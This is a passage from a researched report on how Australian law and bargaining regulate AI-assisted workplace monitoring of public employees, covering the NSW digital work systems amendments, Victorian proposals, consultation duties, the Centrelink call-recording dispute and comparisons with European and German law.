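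| Tell staff that it records them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell them why | No | Yes | Yes |
| Show them their records on request | Only some covert records | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Check that a score is accurate | No | No | Reasonable steps |
| Limit what it infers | Any "legitimate purpose" | Any "legitimate purpose", with a warning before discipline | Only what relates to its functions |

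Suppose the housing agency in Sydney has logged staff emails since 2015, with proper notice, and now buys a model that rates each person's attitude from them. The Act defines computer surveillance as monitoring or recording the use of a computer, so the agency could argue that it is only analysing old records and needs no new notice. It would still have to use the records for a legitimate purpose related to employment or its own functions, but performance management easily qualifies. That limit also applies only to records made while the employee was "at work", so on that wording it doesn't cover records of private browsing on a work laptop at home.

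A union could reply that the notice must explain "how the surveillance will be carried out", and that adding an AI model changes this. That reading is reasonable, though no reported decision appears to have tested it.

The Australian Privacy Foundation, a campaign group, said the most significant deficiency of the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 (NSW) was its failure to regulate how employers conduct surveillance that employees have been notified about. The blogger Dissent (2011) quotes the group's submission in *Review of the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 (NSW)*.

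Lawmakers had some reason to concentrate on notice. An inspector can easily check whether an employer sent an email 14 days in advance, but would struggle to check whether a model has inferred that someone is depressed. Notice also lets staff keep their private lives off work devices. It helps less with inference, because a case worker who does her banking on her own phone still can't keep her tone of voice out of her work calls.

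The Privacy Act covers inferences, but its enforcement depends largely on complaints, and an employee won't complain if she doesn't know that a model has rated her attitude. Outside the federal government, an employee's protection depends on her state. In 2026 New South Wales began to address the gap through its work safety law, discussed in a later section.

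## How are Australian lawmakers trying to limit monitoring?

New South Wales changed its work safety law in February 2026 to cover algorithms and AI, but most of the changes do not appear to have taken effect. Victoria's Labor government promised a dedicated surveillance law but lost office before passing one. Researchers in Sydney want a single national standard of fairness, but the federal government has not adopted one.

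### New South Wales treats monitoring as a safety risk

Sophie Cotsis, the New South Wales (NSW) industrial relations minister, introduced the Digital Work Systems bill in November 2025. Both houses amended it before it passed on 12 February 2026, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025). The NSW Government described the bill as a response to a 2022 parliamentary inquiry into technology and work.

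The new law amends the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, which requires employers, including government agencies, to protect staff from physical and psychological harm. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but parliament deleted the word because of concerns that it could cover email, according to law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The deletion may not narrow the law much. The definition covers the imagined housing agency's dashboard as well as its language model, because the rule that turns a call red after 15 minutes is an algorithm.

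Section 19 of the Act already required employers to protect workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the employer could do about it, and whether the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) adds a requirement that an employer's use of digital work systems not put workers' health and safety at risk.

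The new section 21A requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by a digital work system does not endanger workers. Employers must also consider whether the allocation leads to unlawful discrimination, or to workloads, performance measures or monitoring that are "excessive or unreasonable".

Section 21A applies only to systems that allocate work. Suppose software sends the case worker a new call two seconds after the last one ends and records how quickly she answers. Her agency would have to consider whether this overloads her or leads to unreasonable monitoring. A model that grades her calls overnight does not allocate work, so the section would not cover it unless the agency used the grades to decide her shifts or which callers she gets. However, it is unclear exactly what counts as allocating work. *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems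 in government agencies* (2026), by the law firm Holding Redlich, argues that it includes deciding how much time someone has for a task. On that reading, a system that sets a 15-minute target for every call could be allocating work.

Section 19 would cover the grading model, but only if it puts someone's health at risk. Monitoring is only weakly linked with stress on average, and most of the evidence is correlational, so a regulator would struggle to show that call grading is dangerous in general. Evidence from one workplace could be much stronger. According to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026), the Australian Workers Union described a warehouse with a productivity monitoring tool where some staff reportedly had panic attacks before work.

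In practice, a state agency mainly needs to understand its own software. Holding Redlich expects inspectors to ask whether an agency has assessed a system's effects on stress and fatigue, added controls, and checked that they work. The agency can't pass the duty to its supplier, so it must be able to explain how the system works and why it is set up that way. A housing department may not be able to explain how a language model reached a particular verdict, but it can explain which questions it asked the model, which calls it submitted, and what happens to someone with a low grade. Holding Redlich thinks an agency that can't show it assessed the listed risks may breach section 21A even if nobody has been hurt.

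Federal agencies follow a separate federal safety Act, so the new sections would protect a state housing worker in Sydney but not a Services Australia call-taker in the same city.

### What a union may inspect

Union officials with a safety entry permit can already enter a workplace to investigate a suspected breach and inspect any system relevant to it. The state regulator, SafeWork NSW, confirms in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that this includes digital systems. But an official would learn very little from looking at a server at the housing agency. Under the new law, the official can require "reasonable assistance", so someone at the agency might have to log in, open the settings and show how the software distributes calls.

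The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. An employer does not have to help if doing so would break a federal or state law. Otherwise, refusing to help with an inspection carries a fine of up to $66,770 for an organisation and $13,310 for an individual, Mallesons reports. Breaches of the safety duties themselves fall under the Act's general offences, which carry much larger maximum fines.

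Only the provisions for preparing guidelines on these inspections started when the bill became law on 18 February. According to SafeWork NSW, everything else will start on a date the government chooses, at least a month after the guidelines come out. But Holding Redlich says the safety duties can start without the guidelines, because only the inspection power depends on them. Either way, the government has to announce a date. SafeWork planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation. It had not released the guidelines by 28 May, and the government does not appear to have announced a start date since.

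### Victoria's inquiry and Labor's promise

In May 2025, a Victorian parliamentary inquiry made 29 findings and 18 recommendations on workplace surveillance. It proposed a law that would regulate surveillance whether or not it harms anyone's health, and that would apply wherever people work and whatever technology the employer uses. Employers would have to prove, through a risk assessment, that any surveillance is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate" to a stated legitimate objective.

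The Victorian proposal would go well beyond the New South Wales *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005*, which lets the housing agency log everything after sending a one-line email. Under the proposal, the agency would have to state its purpose in the notice and show that logging everything was necessary to achieve it. The committee also wanted to ban the sale of employees' data, limit covert monitoring to suspected unlawful activity, and give a regulator the power to inspect workplaces and prosecute.

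The Victorian Government (2025) replied in November. It supported 15 recommendations "in principle", meaning that it generally agreed with their intent but not necessarily their method. It put three others under review and supported none in full. Some differences were large. For example, the committee wanted employees to receive surveillance data about themselves on request, but the government planned to consider access where the data were relevant to a claim, dispute or investigation. Under that plan, a case worker who only wanted to check her scores might not receive them.

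On 20 July 2026, Victorian Labor promised "the toughest workplace surveillance protection laws in the country". The plan, set out in the Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work* (2026), would require employers to tell staff about monitoring, consult them before changing it, and have a legitimate purpose for it. Employers could collect biometric data only if no less intrusive option existed, and could not use AI to track things such as toilet breaks, a limp or a pregnancy without a specific, legitimate purpose.

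The promise was narrower than the committee's proposal because it would have required a search for a less intrusive option only for biometric data, not for monitoring in general. An agency that records every keystroke to improve productivity has a legitimate purpose, so it would break the law only if the law also required the recording to be necessary. A bill might have included that requirement, but Labor did not get one through parliament.

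The Coalition won Victoria's state election on 28 November. On her first day as premier, Jess Wilson dropped Labor's separate bill for a right to work from home, according to Information Age's *Victorians lose right to work from home* (2026). Wilson does not appear to have said what her government will do about surveillance. Labor had planned to make its work-from-home and surveillance laws consistent, but a government could reject a right to work from home and still require employers to justify recording what happens in employees' homes.

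### What proportionality asks of an employer

Monitoring is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, is needed for that aim, and intrudes no more than the aim justifies. A case at the University of Montenegro shows how this applies to a public employer. In 2011 the dean of the mathematics school had cameras installed in seven lecture halls, saying they were to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. Two professors, Nevenka Antović and Jovan Mirković, complained to the national data protection agency.

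Montenegrin law allowed workplace cameras for aims such as safety, if the employer could not achieve the aim in another way. The agency accepted that safety was a permitted aim but found no evidence of danger in the lecture halls. Monitoring teaching was not a permitted aim. The agency ordered the university to remove the cameras, which it did. The professors then sued for compensation and lost, because the Montenegrin courts considered a lecture hall a public place where professors had no private life.

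In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that cameras in lecture halls had violated two professors' right to private life. The majority held that private life can include what people do at work, since professors form relationships with students in lecture halls. Because the cameras broke Montenegro's own law, the court did not decide whether they were proportionate. It awarded each professor €1,000. The dissenting judges saw little intrusion because the cameras recorded no sound, the pictures were blurred and only the dean could view them.

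The agency's reasoning therefore illustrates the test better than the court's. The agency accepted the dean's safety aim but asked for evidence that the university needed cameras to achieve it. If thieves had been stealing projectors, the university might have justified a camera that ran at night, when nobody was teaching. The court gave fuller guidance on proportionality in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a private-sector case from the same year. It told national courts to consider whether the employer warned the employee, how much and why it monitored them, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards existed.

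Some Australian public employers face a test similar to the one in the European convention, to which Australia is not a party. Human rights Acts in Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory require public authorities to respect privacy, and any limit on that right must be reasonable and justified. In Victoria and Queensland, an employee generally can't sue over a breach of that right alone. The federal Privacy Commissioner has also stressed proportionality. Mondaq's *Workplace surveillance could be changing* (2025) cites her 2024 ruling against the hardware chain Bunnings, which had used facial recognition in its shops. Bunnings appealed the ruling.

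### Banning software that guesses at emotions

Lawmakers can also ban some kinds of monitoring outright instead of leaving each case to be argued. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites weak scientific support for such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

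Victoria's Labor government promised to limit reading emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, with an exception for legitimate reasons such as detecting fatigue in truck drivers. Its plan was similar to the European Union's ban on inferring workers' emotions, and it also would not have covered written text. European Commission guidelines say that judging emotion from text falls outside the EU ban. A housing agency in Vienna, for example, could not use software that detects anger in a case worker's voice, but it could transcribe the same call and use a language model to judge whether she sounded annoyed.

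The table shows how these laws and proposals would treat four practices at the housing agency. Section 19 in New South Wales could also apply to any of these practices that puts staff's health at risk.

| Practice | Section 21A in New South Wales, once in force | Victorian committee's proposed test | European emotion ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends calls with no pause between them | Agency must assess the risks | Agency must justify any monitoring involved | Not covered |
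| Model grades call transcripts for empathy | Covered only if the grades affect how work is allocated | Agency must justify it | Not covered |
| Software rates anger in her voice | Covered only if the ratings affect how work is allocated | Agency must justify it and show that nothing less intrusive would do | Banned |
| Software logs keystrokes that nobody uses | Not covered | Fails, because it serves no objective | Not covered |

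### A person to review the decision

The Victorian committee recommended that a person with delegated authority review any automated decision that uses surveillance data and could significantly affect a worker's rights, interests or employment status. Labor included a version of this in its July promise, with the slogan "Humans must have the final say". In its earlier formal response, the state government planned only to consider changing the voluntary standards for gig-work platforms and to ask the federal government about strengthening employees' existing rights to challenge decisions.

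The wording leaves it unclear when a decision counts as automated. If software cuts the case worker's shifts without anyone's approval, the decision is clearly automated. But if the software recommends a warning and her manager signs the letter, the agency could say that a person made the decision and no review is required. The new federal disclosure rule avoids this problem by also covering decisions that software substantially helped a person make.

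The same problem has come up in European law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That reasoning could also cover an employee's risk score that managers nearly always follow.

The committee's reviewer would at least have the power to change the result, but the recommendation does not specify how long a review should take, what evidence the reviewer should see, or whether the manager who bought the software may do it. These details matter most when a system flags hundreds of people. A law could require the reviewer to look at the original records and give written reasons for agreeing with the software, which would make automatic approval slower and easier to spot. It could also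 require agencies to publish how often reviewers overturn decisions. A rate near zero would suggest either that the system is very accurate or that reviewers are not properly checking its decisions, and an auditor could find out which by examining a random sample.

### A national "fair and reasonable" test

In October 2026, the Human Technology Institute followed its *Surveillance Creep* with a set of proposals called *Drawing the Line*. *Drawing the Line* calls for the federal Fair Work Act to require workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable", and for employees to be able to take privacy complaints to the Fair Work Commission through a dedicated channel. Under the proposals, detailed rules could be added by enterprise agreements and by awards, which set minimum conditions across an industry or occupation. A minister could also ban products that pose an unacceptable risk to workers'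 rights after public consultation, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

A general standard would address the weakness in relying on notice. In *Griffiths v Rose*, the court gave great weight to a signed policy, but under the institute's test, an employee could argue that the monitoring was unfair even though she had signed. The Commission has long decided whether dismissals are "harsh, unjust or unreasonable", so it is used to applying broad standards to particular workplaces. A complaint to a tribunal should also be cheaper than a prosecution or a lawsuit.

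Broad wording leaves employers and employees unsure which monitoring is allowed until the Commission has decided some cases. Some employees would also be unable to complain because they would not know about the monitoring.

The Fair Work Act also leaves out many public employees. It covers federal public servants, those in the two mainland territories and most in Victoria. The other five states run their own industrial relations systems for state public servants. The case worker would gain the right to complain to the Commission if she worked for a housing department in Melbourne, but not in Sydney or Brisbane unless her state passed a matching law.

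In 2023 the federal government agreed in principle that organisations should handle personal information fairly and reasonably. That change would help federal public servants directly, but it would help private employees only if the government also narrowed the employee-records exemption. A House of Representatives committee has recommended banning high-risk uses of worker data and requiring meaningful consultation about surveillance, as HR Leader reported. The institute says the committee also recommended a complaints route.

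Ministers have shown some sympathy but have not committed to limits on monitoring. In a July speech, the workplace relations minister, Amanda Rishworth, described a shop worker with 20 years' service who received a system-generated warning over a couple of wrongly scanned items. On 10 November the prime minister announced AI legislation with mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the plan in a press release, *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, which did not mention any rule on workplace monitoring.

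Unions had asked for stronger protections. Melissa Donnelly, who led the Community and Public Sector Union during the Centrelink dispute and now heads the ACTU, told a parliamentary committee on AI that existing rules did not adequately protect staff from surveillance. She called for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work, according to Sugue (2026), in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*. The committee was due to report by 30 November.

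### Cost, confidentiality and duplication

Employers have objected mainly to the New South Wales Act, the only one of these measures to become law. Business NSW, the state's main business lobby group, warned in *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026) of a heavy regulatory load on hundreds of thousands of firms. Mallesons reports that many commentators also argue the new duties are unnecessary because section 19 was already broad enough to cover AI.

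These objections conflict, because if the old duty already required employers to manage the risks of their software, the new sections should add little work for employers that were complying. The New South Wales treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, largely conceded the point about duplication when he told parliament that the bill was meant to "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers digital systems. A specific list still has some value, because an inspector can more easily ask for an agency's assessment of unreasonable monitoring than argue that a general duty implies one.

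A stronger objection is that the Act does not define "excessive or unreasonable" monitoring. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, Business NSW asks for the guidelines to define the term. But the guidelines that the Act requires are about helping union officials inspect systems, so SafeWork could publish them without defining it. In the meantime, employers may have to rely on other material, such as the state's code of practice on psychological hazards. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, also published guidance on AI in July 2026. The guidance warns that introducing or changing such technology can create new safety risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

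The most heated dispute is over confidentiality. Business groups fear that union officials could see emails, payroll and personnel files. A public agency has more reason to worry than most, since its call records are full of tenants' private details. Supporters can reply that an official must suspect a breach to which the system is relevant, and that privacy law still applies. Agencies could also use invented callers to show how the software allocates work without revealing anyone's file.

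The privacy exception could also let employers block too many inspections. Almost every record in a housing agency's phone system is about a tenant or an employee, so a reluctant manager might claim that any inspection would break privacy law. The guidelines could prevent this by requiring the agency to remove names or provide a demonstration before refusing an inspection.

Business NSW also argued that the state should not move ahead of the rest of the country. A national review of the model safety laws, which most states copy, called in October 2026 for an AI strategy covering surveillance and the allocation of work, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If the model laws come to cover the same issues, the New South Wales minister must review the state's new sections. Those sections may not last that long, because the state's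 Coalition parties have promised to repeal them if they win government, and the next election is due in March 2027.

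## When must staff be consulted, and does it matter?

Most Australian public employers must consult their staff about a major new monitoring system, but the employer makes the final decision. Federal agencies must consult before they decide, while many other employers can consult afterwards. German public offices need the approval of an elected staff council. Research suggests that people find a decision fairer if someone listened to them first, but there is much less evidence on whether consultation improves the decisions.

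### Notice, consultation, consent and co-determination

If the imagined housing agency wants a language model to grade all its calls and most of the case workers object, what the workers can do depends on which right the law gives them.

Staff who have only a right to notice can do very little. The agency tells them what is coming and when, as the New South Wales surveillance Act requires, and then switches the model on. They can complain if the notice was late or incomplete, but not because they dislike the model.

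When an agency must consult, it has to explain its plan, listen to staff or their union, and consider their views, but it still makes the decision. If the case workers ask the agency to grade only a sample of calls and it grades every call anyway, they can dispute whether it consulted properly, but usually not the decision itself.

Consent belongs to each employee, so a single case worker could keep her calls out of the model while her colleagues' calls went in. A Microsoft Teams feature that updates a worker's location when she connects to the office wifi works only if the employer turns it on and the employee agrees. Services Australia, the tax office, Defence and two other large agencies said they would not turn it on, according to amediadragon's *How the APS is navigating the rise in WFH surveillance* (2026), a blog's repost of a Canberra Times report. A new employee on probation will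 rarely refuse her manager, which limits the value of consent, although it looks like the strongest right for an individual.

Under co-determination, the employer needs the consent of a body that staff elect. If the two can't agree, an outside panel usually settles the matter. No Australian statute gives staff this power over monitoring. An enterprise agreement can come close, because the employer can't unilaterally remove a clause while the agreement lasts. The limit on how many calls Services Australia's quality checkers may assess is protected this way.

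### What triggers the duty in Australia

Australian public employees may have consultation rights under several laws at once.

| Source of the duty | What triggers it | When the employer must consult | If staff still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term under the Fair Work Act | A definite decision on a major change, including to technology, that is likely to affect employees significantly | After the decision | Employer decides, and staff can start a dispute |
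| Common term in federal public service agreements | A proposed change to work practices, policies or rosters, or another change with a material effect on staff | Before the decision | Agency head decides, and staff can start a dispute |
| Work health and safety Acts | A matter that directly affects workers' health or safety | While assessing risks and proposing changes | Employer decides, but a staff representative or inspector can step in |
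| ACT Workplace Privacy Act | Surveillance that requires notice | Before it starts | Employer decides, and inspectors can enforce the duty |

The Fair Work Act requires every enterprise agreement to contain a consultation term. If an agreement lacks a proper one, the law inserts a model term, according to a Fair Work Commission decision about a shipping company. The version on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) applies once the employer "has made a definite decision". It lists job losses, different hours and retraining among the significant effects, but not monitoring. It also lets the employer withhold commercially sensitive information, which may include how a vendor's model works. An agency that added a grading model to its existing call recordings could argue that nobody's job had changed enough to require consultation.

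The Australian Public Service Commission, which sets employment policy for federal agencies, told them in *Circular 2022/08* (2022) to go beyond the model term and consult before a final decision wherever practical. According to *APS consultation*, by the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), the union made that policy an enforceable right in 2023 by winning a common term for the whole service. A guide by the CSIRO Staff Association (2024), which represents employees of the national science agency, describes a similar clause. Its triggers include new or changed policies and work practices, which would almost certainly cover grading every call, and management must give staff the relevant information in time to influence the decision.

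Some decisions are made above the agency. The 2022 circular gives the example of a Cabinet decision on the Budget, where staff would have a say only over how the agency carries it out. If ministers require a department to adopt an AI system, its employees may therefore have no say over the most important question, which is whether to adopt it.

Safety law covers both state and federal agencies. An employer must share information with affected workers, give them a reasonable chance to contribute, take their views into account and tell them the outcome. An elected health and safety representative can issue a notice requiring the employer to fix a suspected breach, and the employer must comply or ask the regulator to review it. Staff therefore have more leverage if they can link monitoring to stress than if they object to it on principle. The *Digital Work Systems Tool*, a union guide for these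 representatives, lists software to look into, including programs that log keystrokes or automatically rate customer calls.

The ACT's surveillance Act requires employers to consult workers in good faith, giving them a genuine chance to influence how the surveillance works. This duty is not limited to major changes, so a single new camera can trigger it. However, the Act probably does not bind federal agencies.

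An employer can still ignore its duty to consult for a long time if nobody objects. NSW Trustee & Guardian, a state agency that manages money for people who cannot do so themselves, introduced an AI policy in April 2025 without consulting the union, the PSA. The union raised this with managers in August 2026. According to the union's own account, *Members' win* (2026), managers conceded that they should have consulted and promised to consult on a new draft.

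### What the Fair Work Commission can order

A union that thinks an employer skipped consultation can use the disputes procedure in its agreement, which normally leads to the Fair Work Commission. A member of the Commission first tries to help the parties settle. The Commission can impose a binding decision only if the agreement allows it.

Many consultation disputes end with a promise of more information. In April 2025 a union complained about consultation at the Australian National University. The parties settled at a conference 13 days later, and the university agreed to give the union and staff further details in writing (Fair Work Commission, *National Tertiary Education Industry Union v The Australian National University*, 2025). The Community and Public Sector Union's 2016 dispute with CSIRO over a restructure went to at least two conciliation conferences (Fair Work Commission, *CPSU,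 the Community and Public Sector Union v CSIRO*, 2016).

The Commission has also ruled on a public-sector case. The Australian Federal Police's enterprise agreement provides for a consultative committee, which the police association said the force had not set up properly. Conciliation failed, so both sides asked for a ruling, according to Fair Work Mate's *Police Federation of Australia v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission found that the committee could not begin until the parties had expressly agreed on its structure, terms of reference and representation, and that silence did not count as agreement. The AFPA (2026), which brought the case, then called for a review of everything the committee had already recommended. The dispute was about a committee, but the same reasoning would make it risky for an agency to treat a lack of replies to an email as support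 for a monitoring system.

The Commission has been less willing to judge whether monitoring is wise. It allowed the private company Canon to track employees' phones by GPS during working hours because nothing in Canon's agreement prevented it. According to the law firm Russell Kennedy, the commissioner accepted that it was not the Commission's role to second-guess the company's reasons. In 2014 the same commissioner found no barrier to driver-facing cameras in trucks owned by Toll, a private transport company (Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission decision approves driver monitoring system*). Unions therefore have good reason to seek specific limits in agreements, which the Commission can enforce.

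Only a court can fine an employer for breaching an agreement. In a 2021 case involving the Air Services Act, the Federal Court of Australia found breaches of clauses requiring consultation over workplace and roster changes. The agreement also required the parties to preserve the status quo during a dispute, but the court did not find a breach of that clause. A union that wants to stop new monitoring during a dispute about consultation needs a status quo clause and must show that it covers the situation.

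### The 2015 dispute over Centrelink's phones

Centrelink staff have argued about call monitoring for more than a decade. When the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) first trialled call and screen recording at Centrelink, the union warned that it could turn call centres into "modern day sweatshops". The department replied that 76 percent of agents in an internal survey felt the technology had supported them, according to iTnews' *Centrelink trials call recording technology*. The union saw some value in using recordings for training but wanted safeguards first.

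The department then signed a contract worth about $400 million with Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, for a new telephone system. iTnews' *Human Services signs $400m telco deal* reported that the system included voice recording and voice biometrics. Recording calls requires only ordinary software, but voice biometrics generally uses a trained model to compare a speaker's voice with a stored voiceprint.

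In March 2015 the Community and Public Sector Union notified the department of a formal dispute. It said management was installing "powerful new monitoring and performance management technology" without consulting staff or releasing all the documents. According to the union's bulletin, recording would be automatic and compulsory, and voice biometrics would track how staff and customers talked. Government News' *Human Services row over 'biometric' call snooping* reports what the union demanded:

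- a halt to the rollout
- all the documents on the system and its capabilities
- consultation before any decision
- a guarantee that the department would not use the technology or the recordings in performance management

The department's spokesman, Hank Jongen, replied that it had used voice biometrics since 2005 to confirm callers' identities, and did not use it to assess callers' moods or its staff's manner. He also said the project team had been "engaging with staff and their representatives" since 2012, as Government News' *Human Services denies offshoring claims, defends voiceprints* reported.

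Both sides may have been describing the same events accurately. A project team can meet for three years without showing anyone what the software can do. Without a full list of functions, staff could not tell whether the new system could score them. The department's assurance was about how it used voice biometrics at the time.

The department and the union had understood "consultation" differently in an earlier dispute. In late 2014 the union objected to a possible role for Telstra in call-centre work. A senator asked the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, why she had not consulted before the matter became public. She answered that the department had consulted, "and then it became a public issue". The department's written answer, Department of Human Services' *Managed Telephony Contract*, lists two teleconferences in September before the matter reached the Commission. After it did, the department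 held weeks of face-to-face meetings with staff and gave them paid time to meet the union. The union said it had won a four-week halt to any outsourcing, according to CX Central's *CPSU claims victory over Human Services for call centre jobs*.

The 2015 dispute appears to have ended without a published ruling or settlement. The union did not stop the new system, which went live at Centrelink in May 2016, according to the Department of Human Services' *Telephony system* (2016). The union also did not get a lasting guarantee about performance management, since Services Australia's checkers now score recorded calls and managers may use the results. Recording is compulsory for most staff. Under instructions released by Services Australia (2026), employees other than social workers and assessment staff cannot stop a recording, even if the caller asks. However, nothing published suggests that the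 agency used voiceprints to judge its staff. Staff's current protections came through their enterprise agreement.

### The federal AI plan and the union's claim

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, published in November 2025, promises every public servant training and access to generative AI tools, with a senior official in each agency to promote adoption. Its chapter on staff, *People*, says that genuine consultation generally gives employees and their union a chance to influence a decision before it is made. The chapter also promised an APSC circular with standards for consulting on AI. The APSC issued a circular on consultation on 11 September 2026, but the summary in its *Latest news* covers workplace matters in general and does not mention AI.

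The government had therefore decided that all staff would have AI tools before agencies consulted them, which leaves only how and when to discuss. None of the plan's 15 initiatives deals specifically with AI that monitors staff, although a tool that helps employees can also record them. Services Australia was consulting staff on AI tools in February 2026, and the CPSU lists meetings there about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Staff at such meetings could ask who will see their prompts, how long the agency will keep them, and whether managers may use them in appraisals. The agency has not published what it changed as a result of the consultation.

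Not all public servants are hostile to AI. In the union's 2024 survey of federal public service workers, more than 40 percent of respondents knew that their workplace used AI, and 12 percent used it in their daily work. Sixty-eight percent said AI saved them time, though this presumably covers only people who had used it. Union members may be over-represented because the union ran the survey.

The union's position on monitoring is much firmer. Its then deputy secretary, Rebecca Fawcett, told The Canberra Times in March 2026 that AI should have no part in monitoring the workforce, at home or in the office, and that enterprise agreements should say so. A complete ban would be simple to enforce, and staff would not have to argue over each new product. But it would stop an agency from using a model to find employees who look up people's files without a reason, unless the agreement made an exception.

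The CPSU included "Artificial Intelligence protections" in its claim for the next round of bargaining. According to its *APS bargaining is back, it's time to get involved*, almost 18,000 members voted on the claim and more than 96 percent endorsed it. The claim also asks for "safe KPIs developed with worker involvement", which would give staff a say in the targets that monitoring measures them against. The APSC's *Meeting Schedule* (2026) listed AI as one of several topics for 30 July. The government tabled a pay offer in October. The APSC's *Proposed Commonwealth positions* says its proposals create no entitlements until bargaining ends, and the two sides do not appear to have settled the AI claim.

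By October Fawcett led the union, and she told a federal inquiry into AI that public servants must have a genuine role in shaping how agencies introduce it. The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026) reported that Ikini Frape, a union delegate, referred to robodebt when she asked what staff could do "to speak up when the system is wrong". Fawcett said 98 percent of a meeting of 400 members had voted to pause automated decision-making in complex cases until the government set mandatory rules.

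Unions elsewhere want more than consultation. Britain's civil service union has asked for "consultation and approval" over AI, according to Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI*. In Canada, federal agreements already require 180 days' written notice of technological change as well as consultation with the union. The union, PSAC, now wants restrictions on electronic surveillance and a ban on automated systems that make or support disciplinary decisions.

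### Staff councils in Germany

German public employees elect staff councils (*Personalräte*), and the federal Staff Representation Act gives them co-determination over technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Each German state has its own law for state and local staff. The courts read "intended" broadly, so any device capable of monitoring staff qualifies, whatever the employer plans to do with it. A Centrelink-style phone system that logged each person's calls would need the council's approval even if managers promised never to look at the logs.

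An office manager who wants such a system asks the staff council to agree. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the next level of the administration and the staff council there, and then to a conciliation board. The board has an independent chair and equal numbers of members from each side, and its ruling normally binds both. In narrow cases the top federal authority can set the ruling aside, because the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1995 that officials accountable to parliament must make the final decision on matters that significantly affect the state's duties to the public. Offices can also take temporary measures in urgent cases.

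The council's power gives both sides a reason to negotiate. They usually write a service agreement that sets out what the system may log, who may see the data, when the office must delete it, and whether managers may use it for discipline. Under German law, the 2015 dispute would probably have been about the same issues, but the department would have had to resolve them before switching the system on.

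In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court held, in a case about a pension agency, that social media pages where the public can post comments about staff can need the council's approval, depending on the circumstances. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court decided a private-sector case the other way. The employer let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, and the court found no monitoring because the company could not see what they typed. The result would probably be different for an AI assistant that keeps prompts on the employer's own systems.

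### Does consultation change anything?

Supporters argue that consultation improves the system and makes staff more likely to accept it. Staff know things that software buyers do not. For example, a case worker could tell her agency that calls run longer in the week after it sends out eviction notices, so that the developers can allow for that. In 2024 the Human Technology Institute ran interviews, journals and focus groups with nurses, shop workers and federal public servants. Participants knew little about AI at first and said nobody had consulted them, but once they had some information they raised detailed legal, ethical and practical problems. The study shows that workers can contribute, but it did not test whether employers who listened built better systems.

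*Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice* (Alge, 2001) reports a laboratory experiment in which people considered monitoring fairer and less invasive when they had some input into it, and also when it covered only activities relevant to the job.

Timing also affects how fair consultation seems. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some could comment before the researchers set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change, and others not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the process was fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards. This supports the federal rule that agencies should consult before deciding, but also the suspicion that consultation can make staff accept a decision they had no power to change.

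The classic workplace study, Lester Coch and John French's *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), compared groups of workers at a private American clothing factory that was changing their jobs and piece rates. In the group that had no say, output dropped and stayed low, and 17 percent of the workers quit within 40 days. Groups in which everyone helped to plan the change recovered quickly and ended up producing about 14 percent more than before. But the groups were small and did different jobs, and Coch was the factory's personnel manager. French and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory and found no effect on output. They suggested that the Norwegian workers had a say only over minor matters and did not see this kind of participation as legitimate. Public servants might react similarly if an agency consulted them about how a monitoring dashboard looks but not about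 what it measures.

Explaining a decision well may bring some of the same benefits as consultation, even if staff have no influence over it. Jerald Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied two private factories that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks. At one, the company president explained the reasons at length and showed regret. At the other, workers got a short announcement. Theft rose at both, but considerably more where the explanation was brief. The study looked at pay cuts rather than monitoring, and the factories may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Ravid and colleagues' finding on transparency.

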